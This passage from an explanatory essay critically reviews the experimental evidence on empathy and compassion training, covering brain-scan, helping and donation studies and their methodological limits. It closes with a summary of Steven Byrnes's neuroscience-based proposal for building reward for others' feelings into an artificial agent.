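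In *From Empathy to Compassion in a Neuroscience Laboratory*, Ricard (2015) describes how the idea for the later training studies arose. In 2007 Singer asked him to feel empathy for suffering people while she followed his brain activity in real time. The activity differed from what she usually saw, and he explained that he had been meditating on compassion. The next morning he tried to feel only empathy, picturing neglected children from a documentary about a Romanian hospital. After about an hour he felt burned out. When he switched to compassion, he pictured the children just as vividly, but now he felt warmth and courage and imagined holding them.

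Ricard is reporting only his own experience. He already valued compassion, knew what each exercise was for, and did the exhausting exercise before the consoling one. He cites Lutz and colleagues as evidence that compassion activates the middle insula, not the anterior insula, but in that study activity in part of the right anterior insula also increased more in experts than in novices.

### A week of compassion training

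To see whether training would change beginners, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues taught compassion to 28 women and a memory technique to 30 others (*Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, 2013). Each group spent six hours with an experienced teacher, then attended evening classes and practiced at home. The memory group learned to picture things they wanted to remember at places along a route through Zurich. To remember milk, for example, a woman might imagine it flooding the airport.

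The women who learned to memorize lists were an active control group, since both groups had a teacher, used vivid mental images and enjoyed their course. But the courses created different expectations, because only the women who had spent a day cultivating warmth had reason to think they should now feel warmer toward people in a film.

Before and after the training, the women watched 24 silent film clips, each 10 to 18 seconds long, in a scanner. Half showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed everyday activities. After each clip, participants rated their empathy, positive feeling and negative feeling from 0 to 10. The researchers had prepared three matched sets of clips so that nobody would see the same clip twice.

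The film task doesn't directly measure compassion or empathic distress. A participant who feels sorry for the crying woman and one who wants to look away may both report negative feeling. Some participants may also have rated their compassion when asked about empathy, since before training, empathy ratings for clips showing suffering correlated at .34 with the empathic concern scale.

Positive feeling rose in the compassion group by about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, but it did not rise in the memory group. Klimecki and colleagues had also expected negative feeling to fall, but it did not. The compassion group's positive ratings also rose for clips of everyday life, with no clear difference between these and the clips of suffering, so the training may partly have taught participants to feel better about whatever they watched.

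Before training, women in the compassion group who reported more empathy also reported more negative feeling (*r* = .69). After training, the correlation was only .15, while in the memory group it stayed high. The women may have learned to empathize without becoming upset, or they may have begun to use the word "empathy" differently, since their empathy ratings rose even for people who were just going about their day. Klimecki and colleagues mention that rise as a possible explanation.

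Compared with the memory group, the compassion group's brain responses to suffering increased in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen (part of the striatum), the pallidum, and the midbrain area that contains the ventral tegmental area. The team had chosen these regions in advance based on earlier training experiments, which makes weaker changes easier to detect. The result fits other brain-scan studies linking compassion to reward regions. But activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex was already correlated with positive feeling before training, so its increase may show only that the women felt better.

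The researchers also encouraged participants to use their training during the second scan, so the experiment shows what people can do when prompted after a short course. It does not show how they would react to an accident in the street a month later.

### Empathy training followed by compassion training

In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki, Leiberg, Ricard and Singer tested whether compassion could undo the effects of sharing too much of others' pain. They trained 25 women first in empathy and then in compassion, while 28 others did two rounds of memory training.

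Each stage lasted about a week and consisted of a full day of training, one-hour evening sessions and practice at home. Klimecki and Singer explain that in the first stage the women imagined a series of people and tried to feel each person's suffering as their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain." In the second stage they cultivated kindness toward others, including people who were suffering. The women did the film task in the scanner before the training and after each stage.

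| Scan | Training just completed | Change in ratings | Change in brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Starting level | Starting level |
| Second | Empathy | Empathy and negative feeling rose | Increased in the anterior insula and anterior midcingulate cortex |
| Third | Compassion | Negative feeling returned to its starting level and positive feeling rose | Increased in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, ventral striatum and pregenual anterior cingulate |

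Memory training did not produce the rise in negative feeling or the brain changes that followed empathy training. Empathy training also made the clips of everyday life more upsetting to the women. Ricard recalls that one participant began to see suffering everywhere when she looked at people on her morning train.

These results are the best-known experimental evidence for distinguishing empathy from compassion, because the same people changed in different ways after each kind of training. But in the first stage, the women practiced feeling others' suffering as if it were their own, which goes beyond empathy as Singer defines it and is closer to what she calls empathic distress. It is therefore not surprising that the exercise upset them. A nurse who shares some of a burned boy's pain, but always remembers that it is his, might not become more upset with practice.

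Klimecki and her coauthors describe the regions that changed after the two stages as non-overlapping, meaning that no area showed a statistically significant increase after both. The insula could still have been active during compassion, and other studies have found that it is.

### What the fixed order leaves open

Every woman in the emotion group learned empathy first. The third scan is hard to interpret because the women had by then stopped practicing empathy as well as learned compassion. Their mood may have recovered simply because they were no longer spending the week sharing other people's pain. Comparing them with the memory group can't rule this out, since its members never went through the upsetting week of empathy training. A fuller experiment would randomly assign people to several training sequences.

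| First week | Second week | What this group would help show |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Compassion | Whether the original result holds up |
| Empathy | Memory | Whether negative feeling falls once people stop practicing empathy |
| Compassion | Empathy | Whether learning compassion first prevents the rise in negative feeling |
| Memory | Compassion | Whether compassion training has the same effect on people who are not already upset |

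The second row is the most relevant to the claim that compassion reversed the damage, and the third is the most relevant to training nurses, who would want protection before they start on a burn unit.

Zeng, Chio and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, class both training studies as not randomized. The groups' ages in the two-stage study fit that classification. The emotion group averaged 25.9 years and the memory group 22.9, and random assignment would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries. The age difference probably doesn't explain the results, but whatever put older women in the emotion group may also have made them respond differently to emotional training.

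The samples were also small. With groups of 25 and 28 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, so the team could easily have missed smaller differences. All the participants were women, most of them in their twenties.

Participants could also guess what the researchers expected, since someone who has repeated "I share your pain" for a week knows which ratings should go up. The brain scans are some evidence that participants weren't just giving the expected ratings to be polite, because people can't simply decide to activate the ventral striatum. But they can try harder to imagine a scene or think about something pleasant, and either might change the scan results.

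The amount of practice was unrelated to every outcome in the two-stage study. It also made no difference in the earlier study, where women reported between 45 minutes and 11 hours of practice at home. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 22 interventions, and only 5 had significant results for more than half of the tested links between practice and outcomes. These results are weak evidence against the training. People who practiced more might be expected to change more if practice caused the changes, but people keep poor records of their practice, and those who struggle may practice more. The results do leave open the possibility that the teacher, the group and the participants' expectations caused some of the changes.

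The two-stage study also did not measure helping. A woman who feels less upset by film of an earthquake victim might be more willing to help her, or might just find the film easier to watch.

### Why negative feeling fell in one study and not the other

Negative feeling fell after compassion training in the two-stage study but not in the earlier one, most likely because the women started compassion training from different levels. Empathy training had already raised negative feeling in the two-stage study, whereas nothing had raised it in the earlier one. In both studies, women who had just completed compassion training felt about as bad about other people's suffering as they had before any training.

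On this reading, compassion removes only the excess pain of seeing someone suffer and leaves the ordinary pain in place. That would suit a nurse, who needs to notice that the boy is hurting. But the excess may have faded by itself, in which case compassion training added positive feeling and didn't change negative feeling in either study.

The content of the courses may also have mattered. Klimecki and Singer say they explicitly included kindness toward suffering people in the two-stage study because the women had just been practicing empathy with suffering. The earlier course concentrated on general benevolence, though it did include a person in difficulty. The two studies can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

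### Evidence from other training studies

No other team appears to have repeated the two-stage experiment with the order reversed. Some of its findings have more support than others. A randomized trial by Barbara Fredrickson's group, reviewed by Zeng and colleagues, supports the finding that positive feelings rose without a fall in negative ones. The group assigned 139 working adults to seven weeks of loving-kindness meditation or a waiting list. Those who meditated reported more positive emotions in daily life, but their negative emotions did not clearly change.

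Few trials have measured compassion and distress separately. Wallmark, Safarzadeh and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting Altruism Through Meditation*, randomly assigned 20 people to eight weeks of Buddhist meditation and 22 to a waiting list. They found only a trend toward people feeling compassion rather than distress when they saw someone in need. Zeng and colleagues also describe a nonrandomized study of 107 counseling students. Compassion rose among those who meditated, but not significantly more than among students who learned interpersonal skills, and distress did not change.

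The brain findings are less certain. In a randomized trial led by Jennifer Mascaro, compassion training, compared with health discussions, changed neither participants' brain responses to other people's pain nor their ratings. The trial had about 20 people, so it could have missed a real effect. An earlier result from the same trial is harder to reconcile with the idea that sharing pain drives people away, because those whose anterior insula responded most to others' pain before the course later practiced compassion more.

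Singer's later work suggests that the order of training matters. Her ReSource Project trained people for months in separate modules on attention, on perspective taking, and on care and gratitude. *Differential benefits of mental training types* reports that compassion ratings for people telling sad stories rose most after the care module. Compared with people who only repeated the tests, the estimated gain was 0.68 in the group that took the care module second, before perspective taking. It was 0.22 in a group that took the module last and 0.13 in one that started with it, and neither gain was statistically significant.

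A shorter program delivered by app had weaker effects. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomized trial, participants either practiced mindfulness or talked regularly with a partner about their emotions. Both groups gained slightly in empathy on a similar video task, but neither gained significantly in compassion. A program meant to strengthen care can therefore raise empathy without clearly raising compassion. The trial is not a failed replication, because the partner exercise differs from compassion meditation.

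### Empathic distress fatigue or compassion fatigue?

Nurses and therapists often call the exhaustion that comes from looking after suffering people "compassion fatigue." Klimecki and Singer think it comes from empathic distress rather than compassion. They proposed the name "empathic distress fatigue" in a book chapter whose title was phrased as a question. Ricard is less tentative and holds that compassion does not wear people out at all.

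Their argument is that repeated distress contributes to burnout and compassion does not. The first claim is plausible and the second is much bolder, but the training studies tested neither. The participants were healthy volunteers who watched short films over a few weeks, and nobody measured burnout, which usually means lasting exhaustion, a cynical or detached attitude to the people one serves, and a sense of achieving little. Ricard's hour in the scanner was unpleasant, but he recovered within minutes, much faster than nurses recover from burnout.

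Surveys come closer to working life but can't establish causes. *The impact of affective and cognitive empathy on stress in medical students* (Maximiano-Barreto, Bueno and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 543 students at a Brazilian medical school. Students who scored higher on affective empathy reported more stress, with correlations of .36 to .41 depending on their stage of training. Scores for understanding other people's viewpoints were unrelated to stress.

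This is weak support for Klimecki and Singer, because the affective score came from 14 items of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and apparently combined the compassion scale with the distress scale. If so, it can't answer the main question of which one is associated with stress. The distress items also overlap with general anxiety, so some correlation with stress is almost guaranteed. In addition, the students answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they were asked about stress, not burnout.

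*Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* does separate distress from compassion, in samples of 259 and 938 people from the general population. People with more self-focused empathy tended to feel worse. This is better evidence for the proposed distinction, but it is also only correlational, and the participants were not selected for working with patients.

Maximiano-Barreto and colleagues also cite systematic reviews of medical students and of people who care for the elderly. These reviews describe the ability to understand others' emotions as protective against stress and burnout, and one links higher overall empathy to more psychological problems. These findings are correlations, so "protective" is too strong a word. Distress may exhaust nurses, but exhaustion also makes them easier to upset, and poor staffing can cause both. Low compassion and burnout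 may go together simply because burnout questionnaires include questions about detachment from patients.

In the Brazilian survey, students in their final two years, who work as interns, had lower scores for both affective empathy and stress than students in earlier years. They may have learned to stay calm, grown detached, or differed from the other students all along. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by following the same students over time.

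Compassion may also put a strain on people. In the card-choice experiments by Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht, people who had to produce compassion on demand rated it as more mentally taxing than empathy. Compassion also makes people want to do more. A nurse who stays after her shift to sit with a patient gets home late and sleeps less, however warm she feels. Better staffing might protect her more than any change in her emotions.

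A trial is now testing the claim in health-care students, the people it is about. According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, researchers planned to assign 360 students at random to an eight-week program or a waiting list, and to finish in October 2026. Students in the program practice with a partner every day, listening with empathy for the first four weeks and with compassion for the next four. The researchers use the same film task before the program, halfway through and at the end. They measure burnout only before and after the program, and everyone again starts with empathy. If burnout falls, the researchers will not be able to tell whether compassion, empathy or eight weeks of being listened to reduced it.

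## Whether compassion training makes people help more

People who have learned to feel warmer toward strangers in a film may still not donate money or give up a seat. To find out whether compassion training changes behavior, researchers give trained and untrained people the same chance to help. The result depends heavily on who the untrained people are. People who have just spent eight weeks practicing kindness know what the researchers hope to see and may try to live up to it, while people on a waiting list have no such expectation to meet. People who took another demanding course are a better comparison group, and the best is people who also expect to become more compassionate.

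### A seat for a woman on crutches

Researchers in Boston randomly assigned volunteers to an eight-week meditation course or a waiting list, then invited each to a laboratory, supposedly for tests of cognitive ability. The waiting area had three chairs, and two women working for the researchers sat in two of them. Soon after the participant took the third, another woman came in on crutches, wincing, and leaned against the wall with a sigh. The two seated women ignored her. Within two minutes, 10 of the 20 meditators offered her their chair, compared with 3 of the 19 people on the waiting list.

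Participants didn't know that anyone was testing their kindness, and the three women didn't know who had meditated, so a wish to please the experimenters is an unlikely explanation. But if two of the ten helpful meditators had stayed seated, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Also, 26 of the 67 people recruited dropped out before the training ended. Those who persist with a weekly class may be more considerate than those who give up, and people on a waiting list don't need the same persistence.

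The same Buddhist lama taught two versions of the course. One taught compassion for people who suffer. The other taught mindfulness, which here meant steady attention to one's breath and thoughts, and didn't address other people's suffering. Six of the 11 people in the compassion class gave up their seats, as did 4 of the 9 in the mindfulness class. The groups were too small to show that the classes worked equally well, but the results provide no evidence that practicing compassion was what increased helping.

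*Mindfulness and Compassion* describes a later experiment that used the same waiting-room scene but had an active control group instead of a waiting list. People trained in mindfulness again gave up their seats more often, although they had not become better at reading other people's emotions. The seat test has therefore provided better evidence for mindfulness than for compassion training.

### A treasure hunt

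*Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) compared 27 women who spent a day learning loving-kindness meditation with 32 who spent a day learning to memorize lists. Klimecki's team probably scanned many of the same women for its first training study. Two to five days after the training, all of them played a computer game in which each player guides a character through a maze to a treasure worth half a Swiss franc. Red and blue gates drop onto the paths, and each opens only with a key of its color. Another player, actually simulated by the program, sometimes ran out of keys, and the participant could use one of her own to let that player through. In some rounds helping took only time, while in others there was a 25% chance that she would need the key herself.

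Nobody told the women that the game was about helping, and the two players were seeking different treasures, so a participant could ignore the other player. Helping increased after compassion training but not after memory training, and the difference between these changes was just significant (*p* = .05). Positive mood rose in both groups, which suggests that a good mood alone didn't produce the extra help.

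The evidence is weaker than it seems. Leiberg and colleagues assigned the women to groups by availability, not at random. They also tested the compassion group's increase with a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The *p*-value was .04, but the usual two-sided test would give about .08. The women also played the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has none, and compassion training did not make them more generous. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that people share in that game out of fairness, which the training did not address. This is plausible, since the most common choice before training was an equal split, but they acknowledge that their study was not designed to test it.

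### An unfair division of money

Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*, randomly assigned people to two weeks of training in either compassion or reappraisal, apparently in the same trial that later supplied the eye-tracking data. Random assignment and a closer comparison group make this experiment more convincing than the previous one. Reappraisal should reduce a person's distress without making her care more about others, so if reducing distress were enough to make people help, both groups should have helped equally.

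After the training, participants played an online game. They watched one player, the "dictator," keep $9 of his $10 and give $1 to a player who had nothing. Each participant had $5 and could spend any part of it to force the dictator to give the other player twice that amount. Spending $2 would leave the other two players with $5 each. People trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average and those trained in reappraisal $0.62, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations.

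This analysis includes only 41 of the 56 people who completed the training, because the other 15 suspected that the players weren't real. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways the assignment was supposed to prevent. Weng and colleagues also didn't measure giving before the training. They partly made up for this with a separate sample of 72 untrained people, who spent less than the compassion group. In that sample, people with higher trait compassion spent more (*r* = .43), so the game seems to measure something related to compassion.

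Forcing a dictator to pay could also be a way to punish him. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* tested this by separating helping from punishment. Compared again with reappraisal training, compassion training increased spending to help the recipient but not spending to punish the dictator. The average sums spent on helping, $1.14 after compassion training and $0.61 after reappraisal training, are so close to those in the first game that the participants probably overlapped. The result helps interpret the first game but isn't an independent replication of it.

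Weng and colleagues also scanned participants' brains before and after training while they used their technique on pictures of suffering. In the compassion group, people whose activity increased more in the right inferior parietal cortex and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex later gave more. Researchers associate the parietal area with simulating others' experiences and the prefrontal area with controlling attention and emotion. The team had also predicted changes in the amygdala, insula and nucleus accumbens, but no result in those regions survived correction for multiple tests. The groups did differ in how giving related to the coupling between the prefrontal area and the nucleus accumbens. Stronger coupling went with more giving after compassion training (though only at *p* = .07) and with less giving after reappraisal. This difference fits the idea that the same control system can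 serve different goals, but it comes from groups of about 20 people each.

### Meditation against a fake hormone

In *Effects of Compassion Meditation on a Psychological Model of Charitable Donation*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 57 people to three four-week programs delivered on iPods. Every day, all participants heard a true story about someone in need, such as an orphan or a homeless veteran, and looked at a photograph of that person. Twenty-one did this as part of a 20-minute compassion meditation. Another 18 didn't meditate but were given a reason to expect more compassion. They read that the hormone oxytocin increases compassion, then inhaled a nasal spray before each story that was labeled as oxytocin but contained only salt water. The remaining 18 had only the stories and photographs.

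Before and after the program, participants heard 24 stories in a brain scanner and decided how much of their earnings, up to $100, to give to a charity helping the person in each story. The researchers then picked one of the 24 decisions at random and carried it out.

| Average donation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion meditation | $17.90 | $19.62 | +$1.72 |
| Fake oxytocin | $24.97 | $20.74 | −$4.23 |
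| Stories only | $25.63 | $19.18 | −$6.45 |

The meditators' donations rose by $8.17 relative to the story group's (95% interval $2.22 to $14.11). About four fifths of that gap came from the fall in the story group's donations, and the meditators' own gain of $1.72 could easily be due to chance. Their gain relative to the placebo group was $5.95, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −$2.33 to $14.23). Reliably detecting a true effect of that size would take about 70 people per group.

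After four weeks, all three groups gave nearly the same amount. The meditators had started lower, apparently by chance, and groups that start unusually low or high tend to move back toward the average. The published standard errors imply that people's first and second donations correlated at roughly .75. If so, the different starting points alone would explain about $2 of the $8.17.

The rest may be a real benefit, though perhaps not the one people expect. Hearing a sad story every day may wear down a person's concern, and meditation may have prevented this. That protection would matter to nurses, who see suffering on every shift. However, *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, which reports this trial's brain scans, found no clear sign of it in the areas where the story group's responses had dropped most. The meditators also completed fewer daily sessions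 (21 of 28, compared with 25 in the story group), so they had heard fewer stories.

The scans did show a relative increase in the meditators' medial orbitofrontal response, even though the researchers had asked them not to meditate while listening. Meditators with larger increases also reported larger gains on a combined score of feelings and judgments about the people in the stories (*r* = .50). The correlation between the increases and donations was weaker and not significant (*r* = .28).

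### Nine months of training

Singer's ReSource project trained far more people for far longer. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) analyzed data from 332 adults in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*. Ninety had no training, and the others took one or more of the project's three-month modules, practicing for about half an hour a day.

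Böckler and colleagues combined several tests into one score for altruistic behavior. These included donations to real charities, the treasure hunt, the dictator game, and choices about how much to give up for friends and strangers. Punishing unfair players counted toward a second score, and questionnaires about people's own helpfulness counted toward a third.

| Module | Altruistic behavior | Self-described helpfulness, compared with no training |
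|---|---|---|
| Attention | No significant gain | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Care and compassion | 0.30 standard deviations higher than with no training | 0.40 higher |
| Perspective taking | No significant gain | 0.36 higher |

An effect of 0.30 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of the untrained group. None of the modules affected punishment. Singer sums up the project as "it matters what you practice," and the middle column of the table is some evidence for that. But Böckler and colleagues' main tests compared each module with no training, so a significant gain after one module and none after another doesn't show that the two differ. And one of the three groups that took the care module showed no reliable change in altruistic behavior over the whole period.

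All three modules made people describe themselves as more helpful, but these changes in self-reports had almost no correlation with changes in behavior (r = −.02). Researchers who measure only self-reports could therefore conclude that any of these modules makes people kinder.

### How large is the effect?

The table shows the difference in helping after training, measured in standard deviations. The figures for the seat test and the treasure hunt are converted from the published results.

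| Trial | Comparison group | People compared | Advantage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat test in Boston | Waiting list | 39 | 0.92 |
| Böckler and colleagues, care module | No training | Over 300 | 0.30 |
| Ashar and colleagues | Daily stories | About 38 | 0.89 |
| Leiberg and colleagues | Memory training | 59 | 0.53 |
| Weng and colleagues | Reappraisal training | 41 | 0.65 |
| Ashar and colleagues | Fake oxytocin | About 38 | 0.48, not significant |

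The trials differ in many other ways, so their comparison groups can't explain all the differences in results. But within Ashar's trial, the same meditators took the same test, and their advantage was smaller by almost half when they were compared with a group that also expected to become more compassionate.

The largest trial found the smallest effect, which is common when small trials get attention only if they succeed. If the true effect is 0.30, a trial with about 20 people in each group, like the one that used the money game, has roughly a 15% chance of detecting it, and any effect it does detect will look at least twice as large as it really is. Three months of practice with a teacher may also work better than two weeks with recordings, so the true effect of a short course could be smaller still.

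Meta-analyses have found more favorable average effects, mostly because they include self-reports. In 2018, Christina Luberto and colleagues combined 26 randomized meditation trials, with 1,714 participants in total, and found an average gain of 0.40 standard deviations across empathy, compassion and helping combined. The same year, Ute Kreplin and colleagues found that compassion rose in trials that used a waiting list but not in those with an active control group. It also rose only when the meditation teacher co-authored the study. The lama in Boston and the teacher who developed the meditations for Ashar's trial were both co-authors of their respective trials.

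Dressel, Nero and colleagues (2026), in *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses after meditation training*, mention a more recent meta-analysis in which self-reported empathy and compassion were among the outcomes that improved most reliably. But they add that most of the compassion studies in it measured self-compassion.

Their own trial used a well-matched comparison. For four weeks, 55 people followed recorded loving-kindness meditations for 15 minutes a day, six days a week, while 53 others followed muscle-relaxation recordings. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses. Neither group gained in trait compassion or perspective taking, although both became less lonely. Scales that ask people what they are generally like may be slow to reflect changes over four weeks. The trial didn't measure helping. Half of the participants also had a brain scan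 while they felt pain and watched someone else in pain. They were scanned only after the training, so the scans can't show whether meditation changed how closely a person's brain response to another's pain resembles the response to their own.

### Expectation and the wish to please

A compassion course could increase helping in the laboratory without changing how participants feel when they see someone suffer. Some participants may believe the course has made them kinder and try to live up to that belief, which is an expectation effect. Others may not believe this but help because they like the researchers and can guess what they want, which psychologists call a demand effect.

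Ashar's placebo group allows a rough estimate of how much both contribute. All but one of these participants believed they took real oxytocin, and the researchers told them that the study was about compassion and donations. Their giving fell $2.22 less than the story group's, which is about a quarter of the meditators' $8.17 advantage. With so few people, the true share could be anything from none to all of it.

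Other results from the trial suggest that expectation is not the main cause. Donations fell in the placebo spray group, whereas they should have risen if expectation were driving the effect. People who expected more from their program also didn't increase their giving more than others (*r* = −.04). But a placebo controls only for the expectations it creates, and people may expect a hormone to work at once and wear off, while they expect meditation to change them slowly. The spray also took two minutes a day, compared with 20 for meditation. And the staff who ran the final tests knew which program each participant had followed, so they may have unintentionally treated the groups differently.

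Self-reports improve more easily than behavior, perhaps because participants can please the researchers on a questionnaire without spending their own money. The meditators' combined score for feelings and judgments rose significantly more than the placebo group's, by 0.69 standard deviations, but their donations did not.

*The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises another possibility, that meditation makes people care less about money. Someone who cares less about money will give more away even if she is no more concerned about the recipient. This could explain some of the generosity in the money game and in Ashar's trial, but not why meditators gave up their chairs. It also fits poorly with the dictator game, where women who had trained in compassion kept as much money as before.

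### Less distress or more care?

Even if the training makes people help more, it may not do so by turning distress into compassion. The best evidence that it does comes from the money game, where people trained in compassion gave more if pictures of suffering had become less arousing to them over the two weeks (*r* = −.45). The reappraisal group showed no such link (*r* = .09), but with about 20 people per group, the two correlations don't differ significantly.

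Ashar and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Before their trial, they had 200 adults read invented descriptions of people in need and decide how much of a dollar to give each one. Tenderness and distress each independently predicted larger gifts, as did the beliefs that the person was blameless and that the money would do some good. Feeling similar to the person no longer predicted giving once the analysis included these other ratings. The researchers used the results to build the combined score for their trial, in which distress therefore counts as a reason to help. They suspect that moderate distress leads people to help, whereas too little leaves them indifferent and too much drives them away.

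The scans fit that suspicion better than they fit the idea that training replaces distress with compassion. If it did, the brain pattern for distress from the team's 2017 study should have weakened. Both that pattern and the one for care increased in the meditators relative to each comparison group, although none of the differences was significant.

The donation trial, however, gave participants no easy way to avoid the stories. The treasure hunt came closer to Batson's easy-escape condition, because a player could carry on toward her own treasure. In half of the main rounds, the stranded character also cried and sweated. If the course had made the women more responsive to suffering, their help should have increased most in those rounds, but Leiberg and colleagues reported no such pattern. The women seem to have become more helpful in general, which fits a course that taught them to wish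 everyone well, suffering or not.

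## Building reward for others' feelings into an artificial agent

Compassion training works on people who already have some innate tendency to care about others. An artificial agent has no such tendency unless its designers build one in, which requires specifying what triggers it and what it makes the agent want. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, looks for a design in the human brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a circuit that rewards a person when a friend seems happy and punishes her when the friend seems to suffer. The proposal is theoretical, but other researchers have trained simple agents whose rewards or values depend on another agent's situation.

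### The part that learns and the part that rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. It supplies innate drives, such as aversion to pain, and so serves as the equivalent of the reward function in reinforcement learning.

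In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal is undernourished. They make the animal feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. The animal's desire for food is innate, though it has to learn where to find it. Byrnes expects to find similar small circuits behind social drives.

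### Why genes can't refer to a sad friend

Social drives are harder to explain than hunger. Suppose a nurse reads a text message saying that her friend's dog has died. She understands it through concepts she has learned, such as her friend, the dog and written English. In her cortex, these concepts are unlabeled patterns of activity that differ at least slightly from those in anyone else's brain. Her genes can't have wired "my friend is sad" to a circuit for compassion, because no neurons represented that friend when her brain was forming. A learning algorithm could make the connection only if it received a signal indicating when compassion was appropriate, and the innate circuits that would have to send that signal can't interpret text messages. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He acknowledges that it could be avoided by rejecting his assumption that the cortex learns from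 scratch.

Beren Millidge proposed another solution in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), arguing that empathy needs no special circuit. The brain learns to predict reward from its model of the world. In that model, "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" have a lot in common, so a brain that predicts reward for the first should also predict some for the second.

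In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the spillover would not last. Someone who likes tofu may expect to like feta, which looks similar, until they taste it. Similarly, a child's brain would soon learn that watching someone else eat produces no taste and leaves the stomach empty, and it would stop predicting a reward. Eating and watching someone eat would still share concepts, but this overlap would not motivate anyone unless something prevented the brain from correcting its "mistake."

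Byrnes's argument seems right for any learner that keeps updating on rewards from its own body. It is weaker when other people's welfare reliably predicts the learner's own, as parents' welfare does for a small child who depends on them. But such dependence can't explain why adults care about people they no longer depend on, since adults drop many other childhood habits once those stop being useful.

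### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes's own solution starts with crude innate detectors. One in the brainstem may react to the way a spider moves, and sometimes to a centipede by mistake. Others react to human faces, voices and ways of walking. In Byrnes's account, any of the detectors for people can switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person."

The detectors can't respond to a text message, so the next component is a predictor, a small learning circuit that receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict innate reactions. It adjusts itself to reduce the difference between its output and what actually happens. Because the nurse's thoughts of her friend have come with the friend's face and voice for years, her predictor can switch on the person signal even when she only reads the friend's name.

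Normally, the cortex's model of how the body feels has to match the body's signals. In his most original step, Byrnes proposes that the person signal withdraws attention from those signals for a fraction of a second, while a reflex turns the nurse's eyes and thoughts toward the other person. Her model of bodily feelings can then settle on whatever fits what she is thinking about. If that is a burned boy who is screaming, the pattern for pain becomes active.

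Another predictor has learned over the nurse's life which of these patterns accompany pain in her own body. It also responds to the current pattern, so the Steering Subsystem receives a pain signal while the person signal is on. The two signals together indicate that someone else is in pain, and an innate circuit can react to that combination even though the genes specify nothing about boys, burns or screams.

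This works only if the predictor stops learning at that moment. Otherwise, because the nurse's own body is not in pain, the predictor would gradually stop responding to other people's pain, just as the child's brain stops predicting a taste when someone else eats. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while a person is attending to her own body.

The brain also has to distinguish the other person's feeling from the onlooker's reaction to that person. Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor, which receives information about sights and sounds, learns that Zoe's arrival usually means stress for the employee. A second, which receives information about bodily feelings, responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. This would give the Steering Subsystem a simple form of the self-other distinction, regardless of what role that distinction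 plays in human distress.

Byrnes calls the brief signal about the other person's feeling a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and faster than ordinary empathy, and it need not lead to kindness. A bully's brain would produce it too, since he has to register his victim's suffering to enjoy it. In Byrnes's 2022 account, ordinary empathy develops when the signal is strong and lasts long enough to change the onlooker's own bodily state. She then feels bad herself, and may either help the sufferer or ignore him.

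### Friend or enemy

What the onlooker wants depends on a further mechanism, which Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. It starts from a signal that another person seems to feel pleasure or displeasure. A second signal marks that person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and his displeasure is punishing, while for an enemy the signs are reversed. The onlooker's own momentary arousal then scales the result, because it reflects how much seems to be at stake for her. Byrnes gives no formula, but the circuit amounts roughly to

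reward ≈ arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × the other's apparent pleasure

These invented numbers show how it would work for the nurse. The setting runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to +1 for a close friend, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person suffers.

| What the nurse notices | Arousal | Friend or enemy | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burned boy screams | 0.9 | +0.8 | −1.0 | −0.72 |
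| The boy settles down comfortably | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| A stranger across the street stubs his toe | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| A hated rival is humiliated | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +0.34 |

Byrnes thinks very high arousal can also be unpleasant by itself, apart from its role in the multiplication. When the stakes are extreme and nothing suggests that things are going well, he thinks the Steering Subsystem treats them as going badly. This closely resembles Eisenberg's idea of over-arousal, and it is the part of the model that comes closest to explaining how a caring nurse could become overwhelmed.

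Byrnes says much less about what makes someone a friend. He suggests that the setting shifts toward "friend" for people who often bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, and that many other innate circuits probably affect it too.

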